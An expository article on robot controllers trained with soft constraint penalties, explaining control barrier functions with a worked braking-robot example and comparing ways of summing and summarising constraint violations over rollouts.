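# Safety violations by neural controllers trained with soft constraints, and how to measure them

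## What is a soft-constrained neural controller?

A neural controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that maps the measured state of a machine to commands for its actuators. The controller is soft-constrained if its designers trained it with a penalty that raises the training loss whenever a simulated run breaks a requirement, such as keeping away from obstacles or staying within a temperature band. Training can trade a soft constraint off against other goals, such as saving time or energy, whereas every admissible command or state must satisfy a hard constraint.

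### A robot, two obstacles and a goal

A small wheeled robot is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, simulate one that has to reach the origin of a plane while avoiding two elliptical obstacles. Its state consists of five numbers: two position coordinates $p_x$ and $p_y$, the heading $\varphi$, the forward speed $v$ and the turning rate $\omega$. The command consists of two, a forward acceleration $a$ and an angular acceleration $b$. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes under a command:

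$$\dot p_x = v\cos\varphi,\quad \dot p_y = v\sin\varphi,\quad \dot\varphi = \omega,\quad \dot v = a,\quad \dot\omega = b.$$

The command changes the robot's speed, which in turn changes its position. A robot that is already moving fast towards an obstacle may therefore have no command available that avoids it.

A simulator divides time into short steps. At step $k$, the policy $\pi_\theta$, a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, turns the state $x_k$ into a command $u_k = \pi_\theta(x_k)$, and the simulator computes the next state $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$. A rollout is one such run from a given starting state over a fixed time. In Min and Azizan's experiment, each rollout has 50 steps of length 0.02, and the robot starts at rest at a random point in a small box roughly four units from the goal.

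Each step has a cost, $\ell(x_k,u_k)$, which here is 100 times the squared distance from the goal, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the two speeds and the two accelerations. Four units from the goal, the distance term is 1,600, while an acceleration of 10 adds only 10, so a policy that minimises this cost will move quickly towards the goal. The cost has no term for obstacles, so if one lies on the direct line to the goal, the lowest-cost route may run straight through it.

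### Training through a simulator

Training starts from a network with more or less arbitrary weights and repeats the same steps many times. The program draws a batch of starting states, rolls the policy out from each, and adds up the costs along the way. It then computes how the total would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. This is gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. Here, it also needs a differentiable simulator, which can compute how the next state would change if the command changed.

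For a single step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}\right)\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta},$$

where $x$ is the state that the command $u$ leads to. The first term in the bracket is the direct cost of the command, such as energy. The second is the cost of where the command takes the robot. Over a whole rollout the same calculation runs backwards from the last step to the first, a procedure known as backpropagation through time, and every early command picks up its share of the blame for late costs. Nobody has to supply examples of good driving. Min and Azizan sum the cost over 1,000 random starts, and they also give the network some help: a simple controller that ignores the obstacles supplies a basic command, and the network learns a correction to it.

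Reinforcement learning trains the same kind of policy without a differentiable simulator. The algorithm tries varied commands, scores the results, and adjusts the network to favour the commands that scored well. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) write in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* that gradients estimated this way have high variance, and that training through a differentiable simulator needs substantially fewer trials.

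### From a constraint to a penalty

The designer writes the requirement to avoid the obstacle as a function $g(x,u)$ that is positive when the robot violates the requirement and zero or negative otherwise. *SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) uses a task simple enough to work out by hand. A point moves in a plane, each command is its next displacement, and a disc of radius 1.5 around the origin blocks the direct path to the target. If $d$ is the point's distance from the origin, the constraint function is $g = 1.5^2 - d^2$.

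The problem that the designer would like to solve is then

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell(x_k,u_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0\ \text{ at every step } k,$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random starting states. Plain gradient descent has no means of handling the part after "subject to". The soft version moves it into the sum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell(x_k,u_k) + \rho\, r_k\Big],\qquad r_k = \max\big(0,\ g(x_k,u_k)\big).$$

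The residual $r_k$ is the amount by which the robot violates the constraint at step $k$, and it is zero when the robot meets the constraint. Mathematicians call $\max(0,g)$ the positive part of $g$, and machine learning researchers call it ReLU. The penalty weight $\rho$ sets how heavily violations count relative to the cost. This form is the linear penalty, and the squared penalty replaces $r_k$ with $r_k^2$.

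For the disc, with a penalty weight of 100, the two forms work out as follows.

| Distance from centre | Residual | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (outside) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.49 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| 1.40 | 0.29 | 29 | 8.4 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 125 | 156 |

The linear penalty grows in proportion to the residual. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it barely penalizes a small violation but penalizes a large one more than the linear penalty does. Both are in common use. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa use the linear penalty for the obstacle, with a weight of 100, and the squared penalty for simple upper and lower bounds in their other examples. Min and Azizan use the squared penalty for the soft-constrained policy in their comparison.

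The residual is in the units of $g$, which need not be metres. A point 0.1 inside the disc has a residual of 0.29 because this $g$ compares squared distances. Multiplying $g$ by ten would make every residual ten times as large without changing the constraint. Designers can also choose a different $g$. Min and Azizan, for example, constrain the robot by a barrier condition, an inequality on the command that is stricter than staying off the obstacle.

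Only some of the problem's constraints become soft. The dynamics hold exactly in every rollout because the simulator computes each state from the previous one. Limits on the command are also easy to enforce. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa clip each command to its permitted range, which is the simplest kind of projection. But the network controls the state only indirectly, through its commands, and their method includes the state constraint in training only as a penalty.

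Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, explain the word "soft" by where the penalty function is defined. The positive part of $g$ is finite everywhere, both inside and outside the obstacle, so any violation adds a finite penalty that a reduction elsewhere in the loss might offset. They contrast it with the logarithmic barrier, which is defined only where the constraint holds, give or take a small margin. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in the tutorial *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, apply the squared penalty to a stability condition and note the drawback that training on such a loss does not guarantee the condition.

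### Why engineers use penalties anyway

Penalties are used mostly because they work with any constraint, provided that $g$ has a usable gradient. Min and Azizan compare ten ways of imposing constraints on a neural network, most of which work only for restricted families, such as linear inequalities or equalities. They list only the penalty as accepting any constraint, but it is also the only method with an unqualified "no" in the column for guaranteed satisfaction.

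The training program hardly changes either. The penalty adds one term to a sum that the program already computes and differentiates, and the optimiser, network and simulator stay the same. In the wheeled-robot experiment, training took 255 minutes with the penalty and 256 without it.

The penalty is used only during training. The finished controller is an ordinary network and runs about as fast as one trained without the penalty. Min and Azizan measured 0.22 milliseconds on their test set for the soft-constrained policy and 0.23 for the unconstrained one. A conventional safe controller, which solves a small optimisation problem at each state, took 579 milliseconds.

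The weight $\rho$ is hard to choose. Tan and colleagues point out that the policy may fly unsafe paths if $\rho$ is too small and perform its task poorly if $\rho$ is too large; the right value can also differ between environments or tasks. Designers usually choose it by trial and error.

### Differentiable predictive control

The standard example of this recipe is a family of methods derived from model predictive control. In model predictive control, a solver on the machine finds the sequence of commands over a short horizon that minimizes an objective function while meeting all the constraints. The machine carries out the first command, and the solver starts again from the new state. The constraints are hard, but on a fast machine or a small computer the solver may not finish before the next command is due.

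Differentiable predictive control keeps the objective but does the optimising beforehand. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, simulate a neural policy on a model of the system, average the control cost and constraint penalties over many rollouts, and backpropagate the gradient through the model into the network. In their obstacle example, the network takes in the state, the target, and the shape and centre of an elliptical obstacle, so one policy can be used for many scenes. They drew 30,000 random combinations of start, obstacle and target and used a third of them for training. They gave constraint violations a weight of 100, missing the target a weight of 1, and abrupt changes of command a weight of 10.

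The trained policy took 3.5 milliseconds on average to compute its commands, compared with 135 for a standard solver. In the plotted scenarios, its paths are close to the solver's and avoid the obstacles. But the paper acknowledges that gradient descent on the penalised loss does not guarantee that the policy meets the constraints, so it relies on statistical guarantees from sampled rollouts.

Later work has extended the method without changing this feature. *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2025) applies it to systems where some commands are discrete choices, and again relaxes the constraints into penalties. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa replace the network with a short formula. Because they only penalise violations, they check the obstacle constraint after training, on 500 scenarios not used in training. In August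 2026, Wu and Drgoňa still called rigorous guarantees for policies trained offline an open problem, and proposed a solution that rests on several assumptions about the system and the policy.

During training, the main evidence about the constraint is the penalty, which usually falls. Because the penalty is an average, it can be close to zero even when some breaches are large. A thousand rollouts of 50 steps contain 50,000 residuals. A mean residual of 0.001 could come from a breach of 0.001 at every step, or from a breach of 0.5 at a hundred steps and none elsewhere, with all hundred belonging to the few starts that lead closest to the obstacle. The constrained problem allows neither, because it requires a residual of zero at every step. The robot will also start from places that no rollout has covered, so a low training penalty does not show that the controller will satisfy the constraint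 in use.

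## How can a path clear every obstacle and still break the safety constraint?

Min and Azizan plot their wheeled robot's paths from one random start on a map of the obstacles. The soft-constrained policy appears to steer round both elliptical obstacles, and its cost is lower than that of the other paths that avoid a collision, but it violates the safety constraints. A map of positions can't show this kind of violation because the constraints also depend on the robot's speed and direction of motion.

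### Contact, the safe set and the barrier condition

A path can fail in three ways, and only the first is visible on the map.

The robot can touch the obstacle. This is a fact about position alone.

A path can clear every obstacle and still leave the safe set, which is the set of states in which the controller has to keep the system. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this set from the larger set of states that the safety requirement allows. A state belongs to the safe set only if some sequence of commands can keep the system in the set from then on. For example, a robot 10 cm from a wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s has not touched anything, so its position is allowed. But a sensible safe set excludes that state, because the robot would have to brake at 45 m/s², several times the acceleration of gravity, to stop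 in time.

Finally, the robot can break the barrier condition even when it is well inside the safe set, because the condition limits how quickly the robot may approach the set's edge.

A state can be unsafe without a collision, as when a car follows another too closely. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, require a car to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. At 20 m/s that is 36 metres, so a driver who follows at 30 metres is outside the safe set even without hitting anyone.

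The gap can come from smoothing an obstacle's outline as well as from speed. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot controlled by its forward speed and turning rate, and obstacles with straight edges. It replaces each obstacle's sharp outline with a smooth one that lies slightly outside it. If the functions that define the edges measure distance in metres, the smooth outline is about 0.14 m from the middle of a long side of a four-sided obstacle. A robot that passes 0.1 m from the middle of that side leaves the safe set without touching the obstacle.

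A robot that starts inside the safe set must break the barrier condition before it can leave the set, and it must leave the set before it can hit the obstacle. But many paths break the condition without leaving the set, or leave the set without hitting anything.

### The barrier condition and why it works

A barrier function $h(x)$ gives every state a number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. As the robot moves, $h$ changes at a rate $\dot h$ that depends on the state and the command. The barrier condition is

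$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ may fall at up to 1 unit per second when it equals 1, and at up to 0.1 units per second when it equals 0.1. At the edge, where $h$ is zero, it may not fall at all.

The proof that this keeps $h$ non-negative takes two lines. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

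$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0.$$

The product $h(t)\,e^{\alpha t}$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If the robot starts with $h(0) \ge 0$, then $h$ can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. The argument works only if the condition holds at every instant and the model of the robot is right.

The idea behind this condition dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ at every point of the edge, provided that $h$ has a non-zero slope there. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes several early methods that extended this requirement to the whole set. That is safe but far too strict, since a robot 10 metres from a wall could never move to 9. The modern form, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set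 out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, is loose deep inside the set and becomes stricter towards the edge.

A controller that applies Nagumo's test only at the edge has to switch abruptly when it gets there, and according to the 2016 paper, it may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth between commands. The barrier condition makes the controller react earlier and more smoothly.

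The condition also helps if noise or an error in the model pushes the robot out of the set. There $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha h$ is positive, and the condition requires $h$ to rise. A controller that keeps meeting the condition therefore brings the robot back.

For many machines, including the wheeled robot, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality on the command, with coefficients that change with the state. The residual in Min and Azizan's experiment measures how much a command violates this inequality, whether or not the robot is near an ellipse.

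### Why an accelerating robot needs a barrier that includes speed

The obvious barrier function for an obstacle measures how far outside it the robot is. For an ellipse with centre $(c_x, c_y)$ and radii $r_x$ and $r_y$, the appendix to *HardNet* starts from

$$h_{\text{ellipse}} = \left(\frac{c_x - (p_x + l\cos\varphi)}{r_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c_y - (p_y + l\sin\varphi)}{r_y}\right)^2 - 1,$$

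where $l$ is the distance from the robot's axle to the centre of its body. The function is zero when the body's centre is on the ellipse and positive when it is outside.

This function fails as a barrier for a robot whose commands are accelerations. The function's rate of change depends on the robot's position, heading, speed and turning rate, but not on either acceleration, so the commands do not appear in the barrier condition. The controller therefore cannot change whether the condition holds in a given state.

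A function's relative degree is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. For $h_{\text{ellipse}}$ it is two, because acceleration changes speed and speed changes position. The robot in *CAffNet* takes speeds as commands, so the first derivative already contains them and an ordinary barrier is enough.

The remedy is a higher-order barrier. Min and Azizan define

$$h = \dot h_{\text{ellipse}} + \kappa\, h_{\text{ellipse}},$$

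with $\kappa$ a positive constant, and apply the barrier condition to this new $h$. Because $h$ contains the speeds, its rate of change contains the accelerations. The offset $l$ matters here too: turning the robot swings the centre of its body sideways, so the angular acceleration appears as well as the forward one.

The construction works because $h \ge 0$ is itself a barrier condition, $\dot h_{\text{ellipse}} \ge -\kappa h_{\text{ellipse}}$. By the same proof, keeping $h$ non-negative keeps $h_{\text{ellipse}}$ non-negative. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, generalise this to any number of layers and show that a controller that meets the final condition keeps the state inside all the nested sets.

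The robot also has to start inside all of them. Min and Azizan's robot does, because it starts at rest outside both ellipses. A robot that starts close to an obstacle and moving fast may not, unless the designer picks a larger $\kappa$.

The resulting safe set is smaller because it excludes states in which the robot is clear of the obstacle but approaching it too quickly for its distance. The soft-constrained path in Min and Azizan's plot can therefore go round both ellipses and still violate the constraint.

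### A robot and a wall

A robot driving straight at a wall is a simple example of all three failures. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall in metres, $v$ its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and $u$ its braking in metres per second squared. Then $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -u$.

The plain barrier is $d$ itself, and its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the braking. The higher-order barrier is $-v + \kappa d$, and with $\kappa = 1$ it becomes

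$$h = d - v.$$

The safe set thus contains every state in which the speed in m/s is no greater than the distance in metres. The speed limit is 3 m/s at 3 metres and 1 m/s at 1 metre, which is equivalent to a following distance of one second.

Since $\dot h = -v + u$, the barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$ is

$$u \ge 2v - d.$$

Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. It coasts until it is 2 metres away, brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s², and stops 0.2 metres from the wall.

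| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | $h$ | Braking required | Braking applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.5 |
| 1.22 | 0.72 | 1.61 | −0.89 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 1.78 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| 1.87 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | none | stopped |

The vehicle never touches the wall, but it leaves the safe set as soon as it comes within 3 metres and returns only when it has almost stopped. It breaks the barrier condition from the start, when it should already be braking at 2 m/s² but is not braking.

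In the fourth row, the robot meets the barrier condition from 1.22 seconds on, although it is still well outside the safe set, because it is now braking hard enough for $h$ to recover at the required rate. Checking only the condition at that moment would reveal no problem, while checking only the sign of $h$ would miss the breach of the condition at the start. The choice of check therefore affects the total when violations are added up over a rollout.

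Under a second controller, the robot coasts until it is 3 metres from the wall, then keeps its speed in m/s equal to its distance in metres. It brakes at 3 m/s² at first and then less and less, so the distance shrinks exponentially. It takes about 3.04 seconds to come within 0.2 metres of the wall, compared with 1.87 seconds for the first robot. This robot never leaves the safe set. But it coasts over the first metre just as the first robot did, so it too breaks the condition with $\alpha = 1$.

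A third controller brakes from the start, exactly as hard as the condition requires. Its braking starts at 2 m/s² and never exceeds that, and it takes about 3.64 seconds. The distance changes like that of a weight on a spring with enough damping to prevent overshoot. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) points out the same overdamped behaviour in the general case, where the two constants, here $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, set the rates at which the motion dies away.

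On a map, the paths of all three robots are the same straight line towards the wall. A training cost that rewards getting close to the wall quickly would favour the first robot.

### The objection that the condition is too strict

The first robot stopped where it should and damaged nothing. Why call its path unsafe?

The objection has good support in the literature on barrier functions. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) stress in *BarrierNet* that the higher-order condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and it can keep a robot much further from obstacles than it needs to be. Ong and colleagues describe the constant $\alpha$ as user-defined, say it can dramatically affect how the system behaves, and note that the condition strictly has to hold only where $h = 0$. They also prove that a system stays in the safe set exactly when the condition holds with $\alpha$ multiplied by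 some non-negative factor that may differ from state to state. A breach with $\alpha = 1$ may therefore reflect only a cautious choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 30$, the robot could coast from 4 metres to 3.1 before it had to brake.

One can push the objection further, because $h$ is a choice as well. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe a way to build a barrier from an emergency manoeuvre: simulate the manoeuvre from each state, and let $h$ be the smallest clearance along the way. If the manoeuvre is to brake at 2.5 m/s², the robot needs $v^2/5$ metres to stop, and the barrier is

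$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{5}.$$

By this measure, the first robot starts with $h = 2.2$, coasts until $h = 0.2$, and holds that value while it brakes. It never leaves the new safe set, and with $\alpha = 15$ it never breaks the new barrier condition, so the same motion that failed two of the three tests now passes all of them.

So a broken barrier condition does not by itself measure danger. But arguing that the first robot was safe requires a good deal of information that a drawing of its path does not contain.

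It depends first on the brakes. From 2 metres at 3 m/s, the robot must decelerate at 2.25 m/s² or more to stop before the wall. Brakes 10 per cent weaker than expected, or a delay of 0.07 seconds before they act, would use up the entire margin. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The second robot, at the edge of its safe set 3 metres out, needs a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s² to stop.

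The defence also assumes that the controller will brake at 2 metres every time. The barrier condition gives us reason to expect a robot to stay safe from every start in the safe set. Once a policy breaks the condition, our only evidence of its safety is that this run ended well. A neural network that braked later than it should have on this run may brake a little later still from the next start.

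Xu and colleagues show that when a controller meets the condition on an inaccurate model, a disturbance can push the system out of its safe set, but only by an amount the designer can calculate beforehand. They simulate a car with adaptive cruise control under their 1.8-second rule, so that $h$ is the distance minus 1.8 times the speed. The controller's model has a flat road, but the simulated road rises and falls with a slope of up to 10 per cent, which the controller does not measure. With a constant of 5 in the barrier condition, the theory limits the shortfall in following distance to 0.353 metres, and in the simulation it comes to about 0.35. Raising the constant shrinks the shortfall but makes the car brake harder. The bound applies only if the controller meets the condition on its own model, so it does not cover a policy that breaks the condition even when the model is perfect.

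A robot that breaks the condition while inside the safe set can later leave the set if its brakes are too weak. The second robot broke the condition with $\alpha = 1$ while it was still inside, and then had to brake at 3 m/s² to stay there. If it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it goes up to 5 centimetres outside the set. The third robot obeyed the condition and never needed more than 2 m/s², so in this case the supposedly over-cautious rule kept the robot within its braking limit.

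Not every choice of $\alpha$ is acceptable. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixing it by hand can lead to overly conservative behaviour or unsafe motion. A large $\alpha$ delays the braking and makes it more sudden.

The objection is right about a brief breach deep inside the safe set, when the robot has braking power to spare and the designer chose $\alpha$ for a comfortable ride. It also holds if someone can produce another barrier that the controller satisfies, provided that engineers have measured the brakes and every state in the new safe set has a permitted command. But that person has to fix the barrier before looking at the results, because it is easy to draw a safe set afterward around almost any path that happened to miss the obstacle.

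The reply is right when $h$ falls below zero for a safe set that reflects the machine's actual limits, or when delays and disturbances are about as large as the remaining margin. It is also right when a map is the only evidence, because the map shows that the robot was at 2 metres but not whether it was moving at 2 m/s or 3 m/s.

Min and Azizan's experiment falls between these cases. Their description of the simulated robot gives no limit on its acceleration, so we can't tell from a violation how close the robot came to crashing. A violation still means that the policy broke the constraint its designers set, and that its low cost is not comparable with that of a policy that kept to the constraint.

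## How are violations added up over a rollout?

To compare two controllers that both violate a constraint, an engineer has to reduce thousands of residuals to a few numbers. This involves several choices, some of which can reverse the controllers' ranking.

### From residuals to a score

The engineer begins by choosing the constraint function $g$. For an obstacle, $g$ can test for contact, for leaving the safe set or for breaking the barrier condition. The next step is to run the controller and compute the residual $r_k$ at every time step. Adding these up over the $N$ steps of the rollout gives the cumulative violation:

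$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k.$$

Multiplying $S$ by the length of a time step, $\Delta t$, gives approximately the residual's integral over time.

A test usually involves several constraints and many starting states, so it produces one total for each constraint in each rollout. The last step is to summarise these totals, for example by their mean or maximum. For their wheeled robot, Min and Azizan add up the violations along each trajectory, then take the maximum and the mean.

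### The braking robot's scores

Take again the robot that approaches a wall at 3 m/s from 4 metres away, coasts until it is 2 metres away, and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². With distance $d$, speed $v$ and braking $u$, its scores are:

| Test | Residual | Peak | Time in violation | Time integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | $\max(0,-d)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe set | $\max(0,\,v-d)$ | 1.05 m/s | 1.45 s | 1.01 m |
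| Barrier condition | $\max(0,\,2v-d-u)$ | 4.00 m/s² | 1.22 s | 2.45 m/s |

The safe-set residual keeps growing for 0.2 seconds after the robot starts braking, because its distance in metres falls faster than its speed in metres per second until it has slowed to 2.5 m/s. Only about a sixth of the total of 1.01 accrues while the robot coasts.

With the barrier condition, most of the total comes from coasting instead (2.00 of 2.45), because the residual is largest just before the brakes come on.

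The safe-set total comes out in metres because it is a speed multiplied by a time. It is not a distance to anything.

The two more careful robots score lower. The one that coasts to 3 metres and then keeps its speed equal to its distance has a total violation of zero for the safe set and 0.83 m/s for the barrier condition, all from the first third of a second. The one that brakes from the start, exactly as hard as the condition requires, scores zero on every test.

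The barrier total also limits how far the robot can stray from the safe set. If $r(t)$ is the barrier residual, then $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - r$ at every instant. Multiplying by $e^{\alpha t}$ and integrating, as in the proof that the barrier condition works, gives

$$h(t)\ \ge\ e^{-\alpha t}h(0)-\int_0^t e^{-\alpha(t-s)}\,r(s)\,ds.$$

The exponential inside the integral is never more than 1, so if the robot starts inside the safe set, $h$ cannot fall further below zero than the time integral of the barrier residual. In this example, that limit is 2.45 m/s, and $h$ falls at most 1.05 m/s below zero. A small integral therefore guarantees that the robot stayed close to the safe set in that run, but a large one does not necessarily mean that it went far outside.

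### What each summary leaves out

Suppose two 50-step rollouts each have a cumulative violation of 1.0. In one, the residual is 0.02 at every step. In the other, it is 1.0 at one step and zero at the rest.

| Measure | Formula | 0.02 at every step | 1.0 at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | $S=\sum_k r_k$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | $S/N$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Peak | $\max_k r_k$ | 0.02 | 1.0 |
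| Share of steps in violation | (number of steps with $r_k>0$)$/N$ | 100% | 2% |
| Sum of squares | $\sum_k r_k^2$ | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Violated constraints | number of constraints with $S>0$ | 1 | 1 |

Which rollout is worse depends on how the violation does harm. A motor wears out if it runs slightly too hot for a long time, so for a temperature limit the steady violation may matter more. If the residual is how far a robot enters a forbidden zone, staying two centimetres inside throughout the rollout may be harmless, while going one metre in may be disastrous.

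The cumulative violation $S$ cannot distinguish these cases, but it does limit how many steps can have large residuals. Every step with a residual of at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to $S$, so there can be at most $S/\varepsilon$ such steps. For example, if $S = 1.0$, at most ten steps can have a residual of 0.1 or more.

The mean has the same limitation and also depends on when the simulation stops. Over its 1.87 seconds of motion, the late-braking robot has a mean safe-set residual of 0.54 m/s and spends 78 per cent of the time in violation. If the simulation continues to 10 seconds with the robot parked, the mean falls to 0.10 m/s and the share of time in violation to 14.5 per cent, although the robot's behaviour and the cumulative violation are unchanged. Averaging over constraints has a similar effect, because constraints that the controller was unlikely to break lower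 the average.

The peak doesn't show how long a violation lasts, and a simulator that records only a few instants can miss the peak. If the simulator samples the late-braking robot just as the brakes come on and again half a second later, the largest residual it records is 1.00 rather than 1.05.

The share of steps with a violation and the number of violated constraints don't measure how large the violations are. Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 50 equality constraints, for which the residual is the absolute error. An ordinary network and a soft-constrained one both violated all 50, but the mean error was 6.4 for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the soft-constrained one, so the count misses most of the penalty's effect. Counts also need a tolerance, since otherwise a rounding error of a billionth would be a violation.

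Which method looks better can depend on whether we compare mean or peak violations. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim et al., 2026) compared ways of making a network respect the limits on a simulated robot's commands, over 100 starting states. DC3, a method that corrects the network's output by gradient steps, had a lower mean residual than the paper's own method (0.000026 versus 0.000091) but a higher maximum residual (0.021 versus 0.0099).

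Even a reported maximum can mislead. In *CAffNet*'s control experiment, Zhao and colleagues report that the soft-constrained network has a maximum violation of 0.1295, a mean violation of 0.0102 and a 2.6 per cent share of violated constraints. These figures can't all describe the same set of residuals. If only 2.6 per cent of the residuals are above zero and the mean over all of them is 0.0102, the positive residuals average 0.39, so the largest must be at least 0.39, which is higher than the reported maximum.

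The published maximum is probably itself an average. The experiment has 13 constraints: three obstacles, six bounds on position and heading, and four on the commands. Taking the largest of the 13 residuals in each sample and averaging over samples should give about 13 times the mean if the robot tends to break one constraint at a time. The published maximum, 0.1295, is 12.7 times the mean, 0.0102. Min and Azizan generally define the maximum this way, although in a curve-fitting example they take it over all 401 test points. A reader who took 0.13 for the worst case in *CAffNet* would probably be wrong by a factor of three or more.

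### Time steps and units

A plain sum of residuals depends on the simulator's time step. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the late-braking robot's safe-set residuals add up to about 51. With steps of 0.01 seconds, there are twice as many residuals of the same size, and they add up to about 101. Multiplying each sum by its time step gives about 1.01 in both cases.

Min and Azizan multiply each step's cost by the time step of 0.02 seconds, but they don't mention this factor when they describe the violation totals. A total calculated with the factor represents 50 times as much violation as the same total calculated without it. Readers can still compare methods within the experiment because every method uses the same steps, but they can't safely compare the totals with those from another simulator.

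Units cause a similar problem when an experiment has several kinds of constraint. *CAffNet*'s robot may drive at up to 1 m/s and turn at up to 0.5 rad/s. If it exceeds each limit by 0.1, the two residuals are equal, although the robot is 10 per cent over the speed limit and 20 per cent over the turning limit. If the designer measured speed in centimetres per second, the speed residual would become 10 and dominate any sum of the two. Zhao and colleagues pool obstacle, state and command constraints into one figure, which therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

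One remedy is to divide each residual by a reference amount $s_i$ for its constraint, such as the limit itself or the largest excess that the machine tolerates:

$$\tilde r_{i,k}=\frac{\max\big(0,\,g_i(x_k,u_k)\big)}{s_i}.$$

The scaled residuals have no units, so they can be added, but the designer still has to decide that one reference amount of overspeed is as bad as one reference amount of oversteer. Goertzen and colleagues avoid this decision by reporting separate figures for the dynamics, the commands and the states. This is usually better because readers can combine the separate figures themselves but can't recover them from a pooled figure.

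### Why slack must not offset violations

The residual replaces every negative value of $g$ with zero before the values are added or averaged. Doing this afterward would let slack, the margin by which a controller satisfies a constraint, offset violations at other times.

A signed total can hide a violation completely, as the late-braking robot shows. Over its whole run, the signed total of $v-d$ is 0.84 m, which is a violation of 1.01 m less about 0.17 m of slack, most of it from the first third of a second. The robot then stands 0.2 m from the wall, where $v-d$ is $-0.2$ m/s, so after 4.2 seconds it has accumulated another 0.84 m of slack. The signed total is then zero, even though the robot was outside its safe set for 1.45 seconds.

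In general,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac1N\sum_k g_k\Big)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_k \max(0,\,g_k),$$

and the two sides are equal only if $g$ never takes both signs. Averaging first can therefore hide violations but never exaggerate them. The same holds for averages over rollouts, where a very cautious run from an easy start could cancel a dangerous run from a hard one.

Some requirements apply to the total over a rollout. For example, if a robot has a fixed amount of battery energy for a trip, using less on one stretch compensates for using more on another. But driving carefully after a collision does not undo the collision.

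### Cumulative violation in online optimisation

Researchers in online convex optimisation have studied this distinction closely. They model learning as a repeated game. In each round $t$, the learner chooses a point $x_t$, an adversary then reveals a convex loss function, and the learner incurs the loss at that point. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of a comparison sequence, often the best single point that satisfies the constraints, repeated in every round.

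A learner can satisfy the constraints in every round by moving each choice to the nearest permitted point, but this is slow when the constraints are complicated. According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), Mahdavi and colleagues proposed a looser requirement in 2012, called a long-term constraint, which limits only the sum of the constraint values over all rounds.

*Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out the alternatives for adding up violations. Here $g(x_t)$ is a list of $m$ constraint values, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative entries with zero, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector.

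| Measure | Definition | Can slack cancel violations? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | $\big\|\big[\sum_t g(x_t)\big]_+\big\|$ | Yes |
| Cumulative constraint violation | $\sum_t \big\|[g(x_t)]_+\big\|$ | No |
| Cumulative squared constraint violation | $\sum_t \big\|[g(x_t)]_+\big\|^2$ | No |

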